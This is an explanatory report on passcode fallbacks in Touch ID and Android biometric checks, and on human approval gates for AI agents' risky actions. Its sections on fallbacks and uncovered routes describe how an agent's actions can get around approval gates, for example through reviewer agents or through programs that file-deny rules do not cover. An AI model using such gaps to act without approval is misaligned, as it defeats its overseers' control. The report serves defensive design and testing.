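# Passcode Fallback in Biometric Checks and Human Approval of High-Risk AI Actions

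## What are a biometric check, a passcode fallback and an approval gate?

A biometric check compares a fingerprint, face or iris with a stored template before a device unlocks or allows an action. Phones and laptops with such a check usually also accept the owner's passcode as a *fallback*, a second credential that satisfies the same check when the biometric fails or is unavailable, or when the user skips it. An *approval gate* similarly holds an AI agent's action until a person approves it. AI agents are language models that act through software tools, for example by running commands, sending email or making payments. Approval gates are mainly used for high-risk actions, whose harm would be large or hard to undo, such as deleting data, moving money or changing permissions.

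Suppose someone is buying a train ticket with Apple Pay on a desktop Mac, and the Mac asks for a fingerprint. Her hands are wet, and according to Apple's *Use Touch ID on Mac*, moisture, lotions, cuts and dry skin can all stop the sensor from recognising a finger. So she types her login password, presses the fingerprint button twice, and the payment goes through. Apple's platform security guide (2026) describes this as a regular way to authorise a payment on a Mac whose keyboard has the sensor. But anyone else who knew her password and had access to that keyboard could have bought the ticket too.

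### How Touch ID reaches a yes or a no

Touch ID is Apple's fingerprint system. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the sensor only captures the image of the finger, and the Secure Enclave, an isolated processor inside the device's main chip, handles all the remaining processing.

Before a Mac can check a fingerprint, the owner enrols it by entering the password and presenting a finger. The Secure Enclave turns the scans into a template, a map of the angles at which the ridges of the skin run. By design, the template omits the fine detail that someone would need to reconstruct the print. The Secure Enclave encrypts the template so that nothing else can read it, and the template never leaves the device, even in a backup. A Mac can store up to five fingerprints, with at most three per user account.

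After that, every touch sets off the same sequence:

1. The sensor detects a finger, scans it and sends the scan towards the Secure Enclave.
2. The scan has to pass through the main processor on the way, so it travels encrypted. At the factory Apple gives each sensor and its Secure Enclave a shared key that no other pair has, and the two use it to agree on a temporary key for the session. The main processor forwards the data but cannot read it.
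3. The Secure Enclave holds the scan briefly in encrypted memory, converts it into the same kind of map as the template, and throws the image away.
4. It compares the new map with the stored templates and returns a match or no match.

The steps are almost the same with a separate keyboard. The Mac's Secure Enclave, rather than the keyboard's sensor, stores the templates and does the matching. It also enforces the rules on when a password is required. An app that requests the check receives only a success or failure result, never the fingerprint data, as Apple's *Uses for Optic ID, Face ID, and Touch ID* explains.

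The comparison in step 4 is a judgement of likeness, and it can be wrong in two ways. A false accept lets the wrong person through. Apple puts the chance of this at less than 1 in 50,000 for a random stranger when one finger is enrolled. A false reject turns the right person away, as happened to the woman with wet hands. The password is there largely for people in her position.

### Why the passcode is the foundation

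Apple devices treat the passcode as the primary credential and the fingerprint as the secondary one, because the device needs a secret from which to make encryption keys. Each key has to come out identical every time, which is possible with a passcode but not with fingerprint scans that vary slightly.

Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* explains that the device combines the passcode with its own identifier, so an attacker has to guess on that device and cannot copy the data to a faster machine. Each guess takes about 80 milliseconds. At that rate, trying every six-character code of lowercase letters and digits would take more than five and a half years. Trying all million six-digit codes would take less than a day, so their protection comes mainly from the waiting times that Apple imposes after wrong entries. On an iPhone, these rise from one minute after the fourth wrong entry to eight hours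 after the ninth.

A fingerprint can unlock the device only after the owner has entered the passcode. With Touch ID off, the Secure Enclave discards the keys to the most strictly protected class of files when the device locks, and the owner has to type the passcode to get them back. With Touch ID on, the Secure Enclave keeps those keys but wraps (encrypts) them with another key, which it gives to the Touch ID subsystem. A successful match releases this wrapping key. A restart erases it, so a match can't recover the file keys until the owner enters the passcode again.

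This arrangement determines when each credential counts. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* requires the passcode after a restart, after five failed matches, after 48 hours without an unlock, and after a remote command to lock the device. It also requires the passcode when the user hasn't entered it for six and a half days and hasn't unlocked the device biometrically for four hours. Some operations always require the passcode, including erasing the device, updating its software and changing the passcode itself.

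Users can enter the passcode "anytime" in place of a biometric match, without failing a match first. The exceptions are apps that don't accept the passcode and Stolen Device Protection, an iPhone setting that removes the passcode option for certain actions.

Besides offering another way to satisfy the biometric check, the passcode controls what the check will accept in future. Adding a fingerprint requires the passcode, so a person who knows it can ordinarily add their own finger, and the sensor will then report a genuine match.

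Apple defends the design by arguing that biometrics make the passcode stronger. People often unlock their devices more than a hundred times a day, and few would put up with typing a long code each time. A long code becomes bearable if they can use a fingerprint most of the time. That seems right, but the benefit depends on owners choosing a longer code, and iPhones still accept four digits.

Some devices also offer alternatives besides the passcode. Apple's *Touch ID & Password settings on Mac* includes an option to let an Apple Watch unlock the Mac and its apps, and a Mac with an encrypted disk can have recovery keys for an owner who has forgotten the password. Each alternative adds something that another person could steal, borrow or find out.

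### How an approval gate works

A Mac that checks fingerprints may now also run an AI agent. MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026) reported that Apple told developers in November 2026 that it would split one broad permission for controlling the computer and reading its data into two, so that users could see more clearly what they were granting. Such a permission covers whatever the app does afterwards, whereas an approval gate applies to individual actions.

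A language model by itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, reads that text and carries out the actions proposed in it. The approval gate naturally sits between the proposal and the execution. OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of a customer-support agent with a tool for cancelling orders, which the developer has marked as needing approval. When a request arrives to cancel order 123, the model proposes a call to the tool with that number, and the run pauses. The software cancels the order only if a person approves the call.

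The pause can be long. LangChain, whose software many developers use to build agents, saves the state of the run so that the run can resume whenever the person answers. The person can edit the proposed action as well as approve or reject it.

Approval prompts vary by product. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, a typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the exact command. The person can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands of that kind, or refuse it. Some prompts also let the person approve the command and switch to automatic review. The person can add a comment to a refusal, and the model receives it as the reason before continuing with the task.

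The Claude Code program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program allows. Touch ID has the same kind of separation, since the app requesting approval cannot produce it. The separation is weaker for a coding agent because its permission checks are usually a program on the same computer where its commands run, whereas the Secure Enclave is isolated hardware.

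A fingerprint match shows who is at the machine, while an approval shows that somebody agrees to a particular action. Apple Pay needs both, and it treats a single fingerprint touch as proof of identity and consent to the payment. Clicking "yes" in an agent's prompt expresses consent but doesn't verify identity, so the prompt relies on however the computer was unlocked earlier.

People held this position long before language models existed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human's job was to prevent unintended harm, and to autonomous weapons, where it was to authorise consequential actions. With commercial agents, both jobs fall to the user, who often wanted the agent to reduce their workload.

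### Forbidden, allowed, or ask a person

An agent that stopped for approval before every step would be impractical, so approval gates sort actions first. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe the common scheme, in which rules forbid some actions, allow low-risk ones automatically and send the rest to a person. The sorting depends on whether an action can be undone and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

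*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly says that deleting files, sending emails and making purchases always warrant approval, while reading files and searching the web generally do not. It also recommends asking when an action affects other people, costs a lot, or is something the agent has not done before in that setting. Reversibility alone is a rough guide to which actions need approval. Reading a file changes nothing on the disk, but it can expose a password to the agent, which can't be undone. Anthropic's examples of files to put off limits are the ones where developers keep secrets.

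The order in which the software applies its rules can determine whether an action needs approval. Suppose a user allows a whole family of commands but wants a prompt before one of them. Claude Code looks for a matching "deny" rule first, then "ask", then "allow", so the prompt appears. Docker's *Permissions* describes another agent system that has the same three classes of rule but checks "allow" before "ask", so the command runs without a prompt.

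Some systems instead have a person inspect the result after the agent acts and before the work continues, which Zhou and colleagues list as a common pattern. This may be enough for a draft or a code change, but it doesn't help with an email that has already been sent. This report does not call such a review an approval gate, because the agent acts without waiting for approval.

### Fallbacks and uncovered routes

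A protected action can go ahead without the answer its gate was built to obtain, either through a fallback, which is a second way to satisfy the gate, or through an *uncovered route*, which bypasses the gate entirely.

The passcode on an iPhone is a fallback. If Face ID fails to recognise the owner, the owner can type the passcode instead, but the phone stays locked until one of the two is accepted. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a close counterpart. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that requests for approval go to the user by default, but a setting can send eligible ones to a reviewer agent instead. The action still waits for an answer. This is a bigger substitution than the passcode, because the passcode is still supposed to come from the phone's owner, while the reviewer agent's approval comes from software rather than a person.

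A locked phone can still have an uncovered route to some of its files. Locking the screen puts the keys to the highest class of files out of reach, as described above, but apps can keep files in lower classes, and some of those stay readable so that an app can keep working in the background. Software can read such a file without a face, finger or passcode. Apple intends this, so an uncovered route is not necessarily a mistake, but it becomes one when the owner believes that the lock covers the file.

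In Claude Code, a user can forbid the agent to read a certain file. The rule applies to the agent's built-in file tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises, but not to every other program the agent might start. Anthropic states this limit and recommends a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system, for anyone who needs to keep all processes away from the file.

Weak fallbacks and uncovered routes need different repairs. The owner of a weak fallback can strengthen the second credential, restrict when it is accepted, or remove it. These changes don't fix an uncovered route, because a longer passcode doesn't protect a file that was readable without one, and a more careful reviewer still never sees a request that nobody sent. To fix an uncovered route, the designer has to move the check closer to the thing it protects, as encryption does on the phone and the sandbox does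 on the computer. The two problems also need different tests. A tester can find fallbacks by listing everything the gate accepts, but finding uncovered routes requires listing every way to bring about the protected action, which is much harder to finish.

A few cases are hard to classify as either a fallback or an uncovered route. When a Claude Code user answers "yes, and don't ask again" to a command, the program can save a rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt in later sessions on the same project. This is a standing permission, an approval given in advance for a whole class of actions. It is closer to a fallback, because the program still checks each command against the saved rule before running it and uses the earlier answer in place of a new one. To the user, it looks like an uncovered route because no question appears, but the user can find the rule in the settings and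 delete it.

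## When can an app refuse the passcode?

The developer of an iPhone or Mac app decides whether the app accepts the passcode in place of a fingerprint or face. When the app asks the operating system to check the user, it specifies a policy. Under *deviceOwnerAuthentication*, the system asks for a fingerprint or face but also accepts the device passcode (on a Mac, the login password), while under *deviceOwnerAuthenticationWithBiometrics* it accepts only a biometric match. Users may not notice which policy an app uses, since both normally begin with a request for a fingerprint or face.

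### The fallback button

The stricter policy excludes the device passcode, but an app may still accept something other than a fingerprint. According to Apple's *LAPolicy.deviceOwnerAuthenticationWithBiometrics*, the dialog shows a fallback button after too many failed attempts. If the user taps it, the check fails with an error code indicating that the user wants another way to authenticate. Apple advises developers to provide one, such as the app's own PIN or password.

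The security gained from the stricter policy therefore depends on that other credential. Suppose a bank has each customer set a separate PIN and checks it on its own servers, which block the account after a few wrong guesses. A thief who watches a customer enter her phone passcode and then steals the phone won't know the PIN unless she chose the same digits for both. He may still get in if the bank resets forgotten PINs by texting a code to that phone.

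Apple lets developers require a biometric check with no fallback to the device passcode or an app password. This leads to more false rejects. The check fails whenever the sensor is unavailable or the owner has not enrolled a finger or face, so an app with no fallback would turn away an owner with a broken sensor as well as one with wet hands.

Under the stricter policy, the device still requires the passcode after repeated failed matches. Entering it doesn't satisfy the app's check, but it lets the person try the fingerprint sensor again.

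### An answer or a key

Apple's *Local Authentication* says the app receives "only a Boolean result" (true or false), whichever policy the developer picks. The app's own code then has to act on that result, for example by opening the transfer screen if it is true.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used software security guidance, considers this design weak when nothing else protects the data. Its *MASTG-DEMO-0041*, a worked example from its guide to testing mobile apps, shows an app that guards a secret token this way. The only protection is one "if" statement, which an attacker who can interfere with the app can bypass. This is an uncovered route because the token was available to the app all along, and choosing the stricter policy would not close it.

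In the alternative design, the app doesn't hold the secret until the check has succeeded. The developer puts the secret in the keychain, Apple's encrypted store for passwords and keys, and attaches conditions to it. Apple's *Accessing Keychain Items with Face ID or Touch ID* describes what happens when the app later asks for the item:

1. The keychain software sees that the item requires authentication and has the system show the prompt.
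2. The Secure Enclave does the matching, and its result controls access to the item.
3. The app receives the item after a pass and an error after a fail.

An app can also create a private key inside the Secure Enclave, which authorises the key's use and then performs every operation with it. A bank could register the matching public key and reject any transfer without a valid signature. Skipping an "if" statement in the app would then not get a transfer through, because the bank's server would still require the signature. The same arrangement could support approvals of an AI agent's actions.

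Protecting the secret with hardware stops someone from going around the check, but it doesn't remove the passcode fallback. Apple's sample code for the keychain uses a setting that accepts the device passcode, so a developer who copies it gets a check that is hard to bypass but that anyone with the passcode can pass.

The sample also shows how a developer can let a recent Touch ID unlock of the device count as authentication for a keychain item, for up to five minutes. This saves the owner from touching the sensor twice in quick succession. It seems unwise for a bank transfer, because someone she hands the unlocked phone to during that time wouldn't need her finger or passcode.

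### Who can open a keychain item

The conditions on a keychain item determine whether the passcode can unlock it and whether a newly added fingerprint can. Developers can choose from three main settings.

The loosest setting is Apple's *userPresence*, which accepts either a biometric match or the passcode. It works even if the owner has never enrolled a finger, and fingers added later can open the item too. The name is slightly misleading, because the setting establishes only that somebody has a matching finger or knows the passcode, not that the owner is present.

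Apple's *biometryAny* removes the passcode option. The user must have enrolled at least one finger or a face, and only a match opens the item. The item stays accessible after someone adds a finger or re-enrols a face, so a person who knows the passcode can add their own finger, return to the app and pass the check with only a few minutes' delay.

An app can refuse both the passcode and newly enrolled fingers by using the *biometryCurrentSet* setting. Apple's *SecAccessControlCreateFlags* defines it as access with the "currently enrolled fingers" or the currently enrolled face. OWASP's *MASTG-TEST-0270* explains that the protected item becomes inaccessible if the enrolled set changes. An owner who adds a second finger for convenience therefore loses access too and has to set up the app again.

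Apple also lets developers combine conditions with "and" or "or". With "or", the passcode can replace a fingerprint, as in *userPresence*. With "and", both are required, so a person who knows the passcode still needs an accepted finger.

Apps that receive only a yes or no can partly protect against newly added fingers by checking a value from the system that changes whenever someone adds or removes a finger or face. SwiftRocks' *Detecting TouchID fingerprint/FaceID face changes*, a guide for iPhone programmers, recommends storing this value and comparing it at each login, especially in banking apps. The value doesn't show what changed, so the app can't tell the owner's new finger from a thief's. The comparison also runs in the app's own code, so it has the same weakness as the "if" statement.

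### The same choice on Android

Android offers developers similar options under other names. Google's guide for programmers, *Show a biometric authentication dialog*, lists the kinds of authentication an app can accept. BIOMETRIC_STRONG means a sensor in the class Android rates as most secure, and DEVICE_CREDENTIAL means the PIN, pattern or password that unlocks the screen. An app that accepts BIOMETRIC_STRONG has a passcode fallback only if it also accepts DEVICE_CREDENTIAL.

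An Android app can also check afterwards whether the user authenticated with a biometric or with the screen-lock credential. A bank could use this to accept a PIN for a small payment but require further authentication for a large one.

Android likewise offers both a plain answer and a protected key. The app can prepare an encryption or signing operation, attach it to the biometric prompt, and complete it only if the check succeeds. For such keys the developer sets two things separately:

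- *How often the user must authenticate.* One authentication can cover a period of time, during which the app may use the key repeatedly, or the key can require a new authentication for every use.
- *What counts as authentication.* The key can accept a strong biometric, the screen-lock credential, or either.

A key that requires authentication at every use can still accept a passcode. Android Developers recommends these keys for high-value transactions such as a large payment, but the sample code accepts either a biometric or the screen-lock credential. Someone who knows the PIN could therefore make any number of payments by typing it each time.

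Android is stricter about new fingers by default than *biometryAny* is. When a key accepts only biometrics and needs them at every use, enrolling a new finger makes the key permanently unusable unless the developer turns this protection off. The reason, according to the Android Developers reference documentation, is that someone who has the password could enrol a new finger. The protection doesn't apply if the key also accepts the screen-lock credential, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Update documentation regarding auth-bound keys*. This makes little difference to security, because someone who knows the PIN could use such a key without enrolling a finger.

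Even a key that does not accept the PIN depends on the phone having one. A phone must have a secure screen lock before a developer can create a key that requires authentication, and the key becomes permanently unusable if the owner later turns the lock off. Apple's strictest storage option similarly makes an item unavailable when the user removes the passcode.

### Is the fallback a weakness?

OWASP's mobile security project treats the passcode fallback as a weakness when the action is sensitive. Its catalogue of mobile app weaknesses includes MASWE-0045, "Fallback to Non-biometric Credentials Allowed for Sensitive Transactions", which gives two examples, `DEVICE_CREDENTIAL` on Android and `deviceOwnerAuthentication` on iOS.

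In the beta catalogue, this entry was a placeholder with a title and some hints but no finished description. The title shows how OWASP classified the problem, but the placeholder doesn't explain why. According to NowSecure, a mobile app testing company whose engineer co-chairs the project, 89 of the 119 draft entries were placeholders. OWASP consolidated the drafts into 78 entries for the first stable version, released on August 17, 2026, so the passcode entry may now have a different number or be part of a broader entry.

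*MASTG-DEMO-0089*, a worked example in OWASP's testing guide, fails an Android app that accepts either a strong biometric or the screen-lock credential, and passes one that accepts only the biometric. OWASP's reason is that a PIN, pattern or password is easier to compromise, for example by looking over the owner's shoulder. Another example, *MASTG-DEMO-0043*, fails an iPhone app for using *userPresence*, the setting in Apple's sample code.

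OWASP's material is less consistent about newly enrolled fingerprints. In its iPhone example, OWASP recommends either *biometryAny* or *biometryCurrentSet* and calls the latter the most secure. Its separate test for enrolment changes fails an app that uses anything except *biometryCurrentSet* for sensitive data. An app that uses *biometryAny* for such data could therefore follow the recommendation and fail the test.

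Google and OWASP agree that an unlocked phone should not be enough to move money. Android Developers' *Secure user authentication* warns that thieves target unlocked devices to profit from financial apps, and suggests additional authentication before transfers. Google and OWASP differ over whether the screen-lock credential is enough. It stops a thief who snatched an unlocked phone without knowing the PIN, but not one who first watched the owner type it. OWASP's stricter position is more persuasive for an app that expects thieves to have seen the PIN, provided the app has another way to serve customers who can't use the sensor.

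### Testing a transfer button

A tester tries to send money from a banking app. He plays a person who has the customer's phone and knows its passcode, but doesn't know any separate bank PIN or password and can't modify the app. First he tries to enter the passcode when the app asks for authentication. Then he uses the passcode to add his own fingerprint in the phone's settings, and touches the sensor.

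In the designs that use a keychain item or an Android key, the bank accepts a transfer only if the phone has used that item or key. The iPhone's Stolen Device Protection is off, and the Android keys require authentication at every use.

| Setting behind the button | He enters the passcode | He adds his own finger |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, yes or no: *deviceOwnerAuthentication* | Money sent | Money sent |
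| iPhone, yes or no: *deviceOwnerAuthenticationWithBiometrics* | Refused | Money sent, unless the app checks for enrolment changes |
| iPhone keychain: *userPresence* | Money sent | Money sent |
| iPhone keychain: *biometryAny* | Refused | Money sent |
| iPhone keychain: *biometryCurrentSet* | Refused | Refused, and the item becomes inaccessible |
| Android key: strong biometric or screen-lock credential | Money sent | Money sent |
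| Android key: strong biometric only, default settings | Refused | Refused, and the key becomes unusable |

A tester who made only the first attempt would approve four of the seven settings. Making the second attempt as well would reduce that number to two, or to three if the app that receives a yes-or-no result also checks for enrolment changes.

These results follow from the documented behaviour, and a real test should run on the system versions that customers use. In the Apple Developer Forums thread *Keychain Item Invalidation After Interrupted Face ID Reset on iOS 18.3.1*, a developer reported losing access to a *biometryAny* item after an interrupted Face ID reset. An Apple engineer agreed that the setting should have kept the item accessible and added that exact biometric behaviour often changes between releases.

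The test should also cover what happens after the refusal. Once the key is unusable, the real customer can't send money either, so the app needs what Android Developers calls "some fallback procedure" to authenticate her and set up a new key. The account's security then depends on that procedure. If the bank asks for a password that only the customer knows, the man with her phone is still locked out. If it texts a code to the phone, or accepts a password saved on the phone that anyone with the passcode can view, he can register a new key with his own finger.

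Someone who has a customer's phone and passcode can trigger the bank's recovery procedure by adding a fingerprint. Under *deviceOwnerAuthenticationWithBiometrics*, they can also bring up the fallback button by presenting the wrong finger until the system offers it. OWASP's test for enrolment changes would miss a weak recovery procedure because it checks only which setting the app's code uses. To find the weakness, a tester has to go through the bank's recovery steps with the phone and passcode.

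## How much does an alternative path weaken a gate?

Unlike the tester in the banking example, a stranger who picks up a phone usually doesn't know the passcode. He has to guess it or hope that the sensor accepts his finger as the owner's. His chance of getting in depends on the error rates of the two tests and on whether the phone requires one or both.

### Either test, or both

In *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, the Cambridge computer scientist John Daugman, who developed algorithms for iris recognition, calculates what happens when a designer combines two independent tests. He was writing about pairs of biometrics, but the same arithmetic applies to a fingerprint and a passcode.

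Let a and b be the false accept rates of the two tests. If passing either test is enough, an impostor stays out only by failing both, and the chance of that is (1 − a)(1 − b). The false accept rate of the whole gate is therefore:

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab

When passing either test opens the gate, its false accept rate is almost the sum of theirs if both rates are small. The gate rejects the right person only when both tests reject her, so its false reject rate is the product of theirs if their errors are independent. For example, if the fingerprint reader rejects the owner once in 40 touches and she gets her passcode wrong once in 100 tries, both tests reject her about once in 4,000 attempts.

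When the gate demands both tests, the formulas change places. False accepts multiply and false rejects nearly add up.

Daugman's example pairs a weak test, wrong 1 time in 100, with a strong one, wrong 1 time in 1,000. Each test makes false accepts and false rejects at the same rate. With 100,000 attempts by impostors and 100,000 by the right people, the errors are:

| Test | False accepts | False rejects | Total |
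|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Strong test alone | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Either will do | 1,099 | 1 | 1,100 |
| Both needed | 1 | 1,099 | 1,100 |

So adding the weak test produces 5.5 times as many errors as using the strong one alone, whichever way the designer joins them.

Combining can still help if the designer first makes the weak test stricter. Under "either", the extra test can at best rescue the 100 people whom the strong test wrongly turns away, so it has to let in fewer than about 100 extra impostors. In symbols, if the strong test's two error rates are both e, and the weak test has false accept rate w and false reject rate r, the total falls only if:

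w < e(1 − r)/(1 − e)

This means that w has to be below roughly e. Daugman gives the limit as twice e, which doesn't follow from his equations. At 1.5 times e, the combined gate would let in about 250 impostors, more than the strong test's 200 false accepts and false rejects combined. If the designer tightens the weak test until it accepts 1 impostor in 2,000 and rejects 1 in 10 of the right people, the combined gate makes about 160 errors, which is better than the strong test alone. Under the "both" rule, the same limit applies to the weak test's false rejects.

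Daugman's totals give every error equal weight and are based on equal numbers of impostors and genuine users. Neither condition fits a phone. If the owner makes 100,000 attempts in the time that strangers make 100, the strong test alone would turn her away about 100 times and probably let no stranger in. If passing either test were enough, the phone would turn her away about once and let in about one stranger. That is far fewer errors, but letting one stranger read her messages may be worse than making her repeat 99 touches.

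The assumption that the tests are independent matters little under "either", because the false accept rate always lies between the larger of the two rates and their sum. Under "both", multiplying the two rates can make an app look far safer than it is if the tests are not independent. For example, if an app requires a fingerprint and the passcode but accepts newly enrolled fingers, a thief who knows the passcode can enroll their own finger and pass both tests, as the tester's second attempt showed.

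### A fingerprint or six random digits

*iPhone Duo's next-gen prototypes are trying to cram in Face ID* (Tate, 2026) reports that Touch ID has returned on Apple's first foldable iPhone, almost ten years after Apple replaced it on most models.

Apple's false match rate for Touch ID is less than 1 in 50,000 with one enrolled finger and as much as 1 in 10,000 with five. The "either" formula gives the same result for five enrolled fingers at 1 in 50,000 each.

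It isn't clear whether the 1 in 50,000 figure covers one attempt or all five that Touch ID permits. Apple's security guide describes it as the chance that a random person could unlock the device, which suggests all five. But Apple's *About Touch ID advanced security technology* describes it as the chance that small sections of two separate fingerprints are alike enough to match. Another version of Apple's text, which the news site iClarified reproduced, says more explicitly that someone might have to try up to 50,000 different fingerprints before finding a match. If the figure applies to each finger, a stranger who tries five of his own has up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of unlocking the device. Trying the same finger five times would probably raise his chance much less.

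An iPhone allows ten guesses at the passcode. Under Apple's current rules, the waits between them add up to more than 12 hours, and after the tenth wrong guess the phone locks until someone connects it to a computer. If the owner picked six digits at random, ten guesses have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the right passcode.

A stranger who tries five fingers and then ten codes therefore gets in at most about 11 times in 100,000, or once in 9,100. The passcode is harder to get past than the fingerprint check here, so allowing it adds only a tenth to the risk. If the 1 in 50,000 figure covers all five touches together, the combined risk is about 1 in 33,000.

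A four-digit passcode is a much weaker path than Touch ID. Apple compares Touch ID's 1 in 50,000 chance of a false match with a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a four-digit code, but the second figure assumes a single guess. With all ten guesses, the chance is 1 in 1,000. On a phone with Face ID, for which Apple gives a false match rate below 1 in 1,000,000, even a random six-digit code is the weaker path.

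AppleInsider's *iPhone Duo users can be authenticated with Apple Watch* (2026) reports a third path on the iPhone Duo, which lets users authenticate with a watch instead of a fingerprint. If the watch has a false accept rate of c, the total false accept rate becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

A path that runs through another device also inherits that device's fallbacks. *User-to-PC Authentication Through Confirmation on Mobile Devices* (2025) examines a system in which people log in to a computer by confirming on a phone or watch. Someone who steals a phone with a weak four-digit PIN may be able to unlock it and confirm the login, even if the computer's owner chose a strong password.

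### Passcodes that someone has seen

All these odds assume that the stranger knows nothing about the passcode. In *Towards Baselines for Shoulder Surfing on Mobile Authentication*, Aviv, Davin and colleagues (2017) measured how much it helps an attacker to watch the owner enter it. They used five cameras at different angles to film a person unlocking two Android phones, then asked 1,173 people online to play the attacker. Some participants watched PINs and others watched unlock patterns, which the user draws across a grid of dots. Each participant saw ten different PINs or patterns, once or twice each, and had one or two tries at reproducing each one.

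Participants who watched a six-digit PIN being entered reproduced it in 10.8% of trials after one viewing and 26.5% after two. The rates were 34.9% and 56.7% for four-digit PINs, and 64.2% and 79.9% for six-point patterns with visible lines.

A stranger who has seen the passcode entered once has a 10.8% chance of getting in with it, about a thousand times the 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past the fingerprint sensor. If the stranger can try both, the combined chance is 10.81%, so the gate is almost exactly as weak as the passcode alone.

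Real observers might do better. Aviv and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on the risk, because earlier research found that people usually recover more when they watch in person than on video. A separate group of 91 participants watched the same videos with researchers present and reached 20.8% and 59.3% for six-digit PINs. A thief also has ten tries rather than two, so he could miss a digit and still get in. But the researchers greyed out everything in the video except the phone, which made the task easier than it would be on a train. They also used only five six-digit PINs, so the exact percentages may depend on which ones they picked.

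The formula leaves out one way the fingerprint protects the passcode. An owner who unlocks her phone by typing the passcode a hundred times a day gives observers a hundred chances to see it. If she mostly uses her finger, she may type it only about once a week, and she can often choose to do so at home. A phone that accepts both is much weaker against someone who has watched the owner than a phone that accepts only a fingerprint, but it is probably safer than one that accepts only a passcode.

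### Passcodes that people choose

Apple's case for Touch ID includes the hope that people who rarely type their passcode will choose a stronger one. Cherapau, Muslukhov and colleagues tested this in *On the Impact of Touch ID on iPhone Passcodes* (2015). They surveyed 90 iPhone owners in public places in Vancouver, interviewed 21 Touch ID users, and then surveyed 374 people online.

The researchers found no significant difference in passcode strength between iPhone users who used Touch ID and those who didn't. In the Vancouver survey, 29 of the 41 Touch ID users had a four-digit PIN, as did 37 of the 45 other people who locked their phones. The researchers calculated from the online survey that any real difference in average strength was at most 1.91 bits, which is less than a fourfold difference in the number of possible codes. More than 30% of participants in each group didn't know that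 an iPhone accepted passcodes longer than four digits. Some interviewees saw no reason to improve their passcode because they thought Touch ID would protect the data on a stolen phone.

For ethical reasons, the researchers asked only for the length of each passcode and the types of character in it, so they treated 1234 as being as strong as 7093. The study therefore couldn't detect whether Touch ID users chose better or worse digits. It also doesn't show that people with biometrics often choose weaker PINs, although Aviv and colleagues cite it as evidence of that.

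Apple made six-digit passcodes the default later in 2015. Whether this helped depends on which six digits people pick. For *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed* (2020), Markert, Bailey and colleagues asked 1,220 people in the United States to choose a PIN on their own phones, as if for unlocking them. They then guessed these PINs in order of popularity, which they estimated from four-digit PINs that an app developer had collected and six-digit sequences from leaked passwords.

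Ten guesses were enough to find 4.6% of the four-digit PINs and 6.5% of the six-digit ones. The difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the longer PINs were safer. People chose obvious sequences such as 123456 more often when the PIN had six digits. Ten guesses would find a random six-digit PIN only 0.001% of the time, so human choice makes a six-digit PIN about 6,500 times more likely to be guessed in ten tries.

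Longer waits between guesses have done little to protect the most common PINs, because an attacker can try those before the long waits begin. When Markert and colleagues wrote, ten guesses on an iPhone took about an hour and a half, compared with more than 12 hours today. But the first six guesses still take only about six minutes, and they were enough to find 6.2% of the six-digit PINs. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) notes that banking apps commonly accept a PIN as an alternative to a biometric, and warns that a PIN's effectiveness depends entirely on safeguards such as these limits.

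Banning those codes works better, provided the list is long enough. Apple warns users who pick an easily guessed code but lets them keep it. Markert and colleagues extracted Apple's lists by testing every possible code on an iPhone. The lists contained 274 four-digit and 2,910 six-digit codes, and they made little difference to an attacker with few guesses. About two thirds of the participants who saw the warning ignored it. When the researchers banned the 2,740 most popular four-digit codes, an attacker would have guessed none of the participants' 127 PINs in ten tries and one in 100 tries. The ban also frustrated participants, and the researchers suggest that banning about a tenth of all codes would be a better compromise.

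The 2020 study also contains some indirect evidence on Apple's hope. Of the participants who unlocked their phones by fingerprint, 285 had a four-digit backup PIN and 148 had a six-digit one. Of those who mainly used a PIN, 165 had four digits and only 37 had six. Fingerprint users were therefore more likely to have longer codes, but this may be because newer phones default to six digits, and the longer codes were no harder to guess within ten tries. It still seems unsettled whether people choose better fallback passwords when they seldom type them, and *User-to-PC Authentication Through Confirmation on Mobile Devices* lists this as a question for future work.

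Later research suggests that guessing PINs takes no special skill. In *Someone Definitely Used 0000* (Bailey, Munyendo and colleagues, 2023), 210 people each chose a PIN and then made five guesses at the others' PINs. Other participants guessed 14 of the 105 four-digit PINs and 7 of the 105 six-digit ones. The participants' 30 most common guesses matched 8.1% of the four-digit PINs from the 2020 study, compared with 7.6% for the data-driven method.

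TidBITS's *Is Your PIN Easy to Guess?* (2025) reports that 9% of people use 1234. That seems too high for phone passcodes, since ten guesses matched only 4.6% of the four-digit PINs in the 2020 study.

### The weakest path for whom?

A gate that accepts any one of several tests is about as strong as its weakest path, although it is weaker than that if several paths are equally weak. But the path that is weakest against one person may be the strongest against another. The figures below are for a phone with one enrolled finger and a six-digit passcode, and count each finger tried as a new chance.

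| Who is trying to get in | With a finger | With the passcode | With either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger, when the passcode is random | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.011% |
| A stranger, when the owner chose the passcode | 0.01% | 6.5% | 6.51% |
| A stranger who has watched the owner type it once | 0.01% | 10.8% | 10.81% |
| A partner who knows the passcode | 0.01%, or certain after adding a finger | Certain | Certain |

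The same phone is thousands of times weaker against the partner than against a stranger facing a random code, so anyone quoting a single figure for its strength would have to state who is trying to get in. The figures don't cover credentials that the owner loses or leaks outright, which need a different model.

When Bailey and colleagues asked people who was most likely to unlock their phone, 85% named a partner, friend or relative, and only 3% a thief or stranger. In the same survey, 28% said this person would use a PIN they already shared. Many of these people have permission, but 37% of participants admitted trying to get into someone else's phone without that person's knowledge. In the 2015 Vancouver survey, 52 of the 90 participants had shared their passcode with someone.

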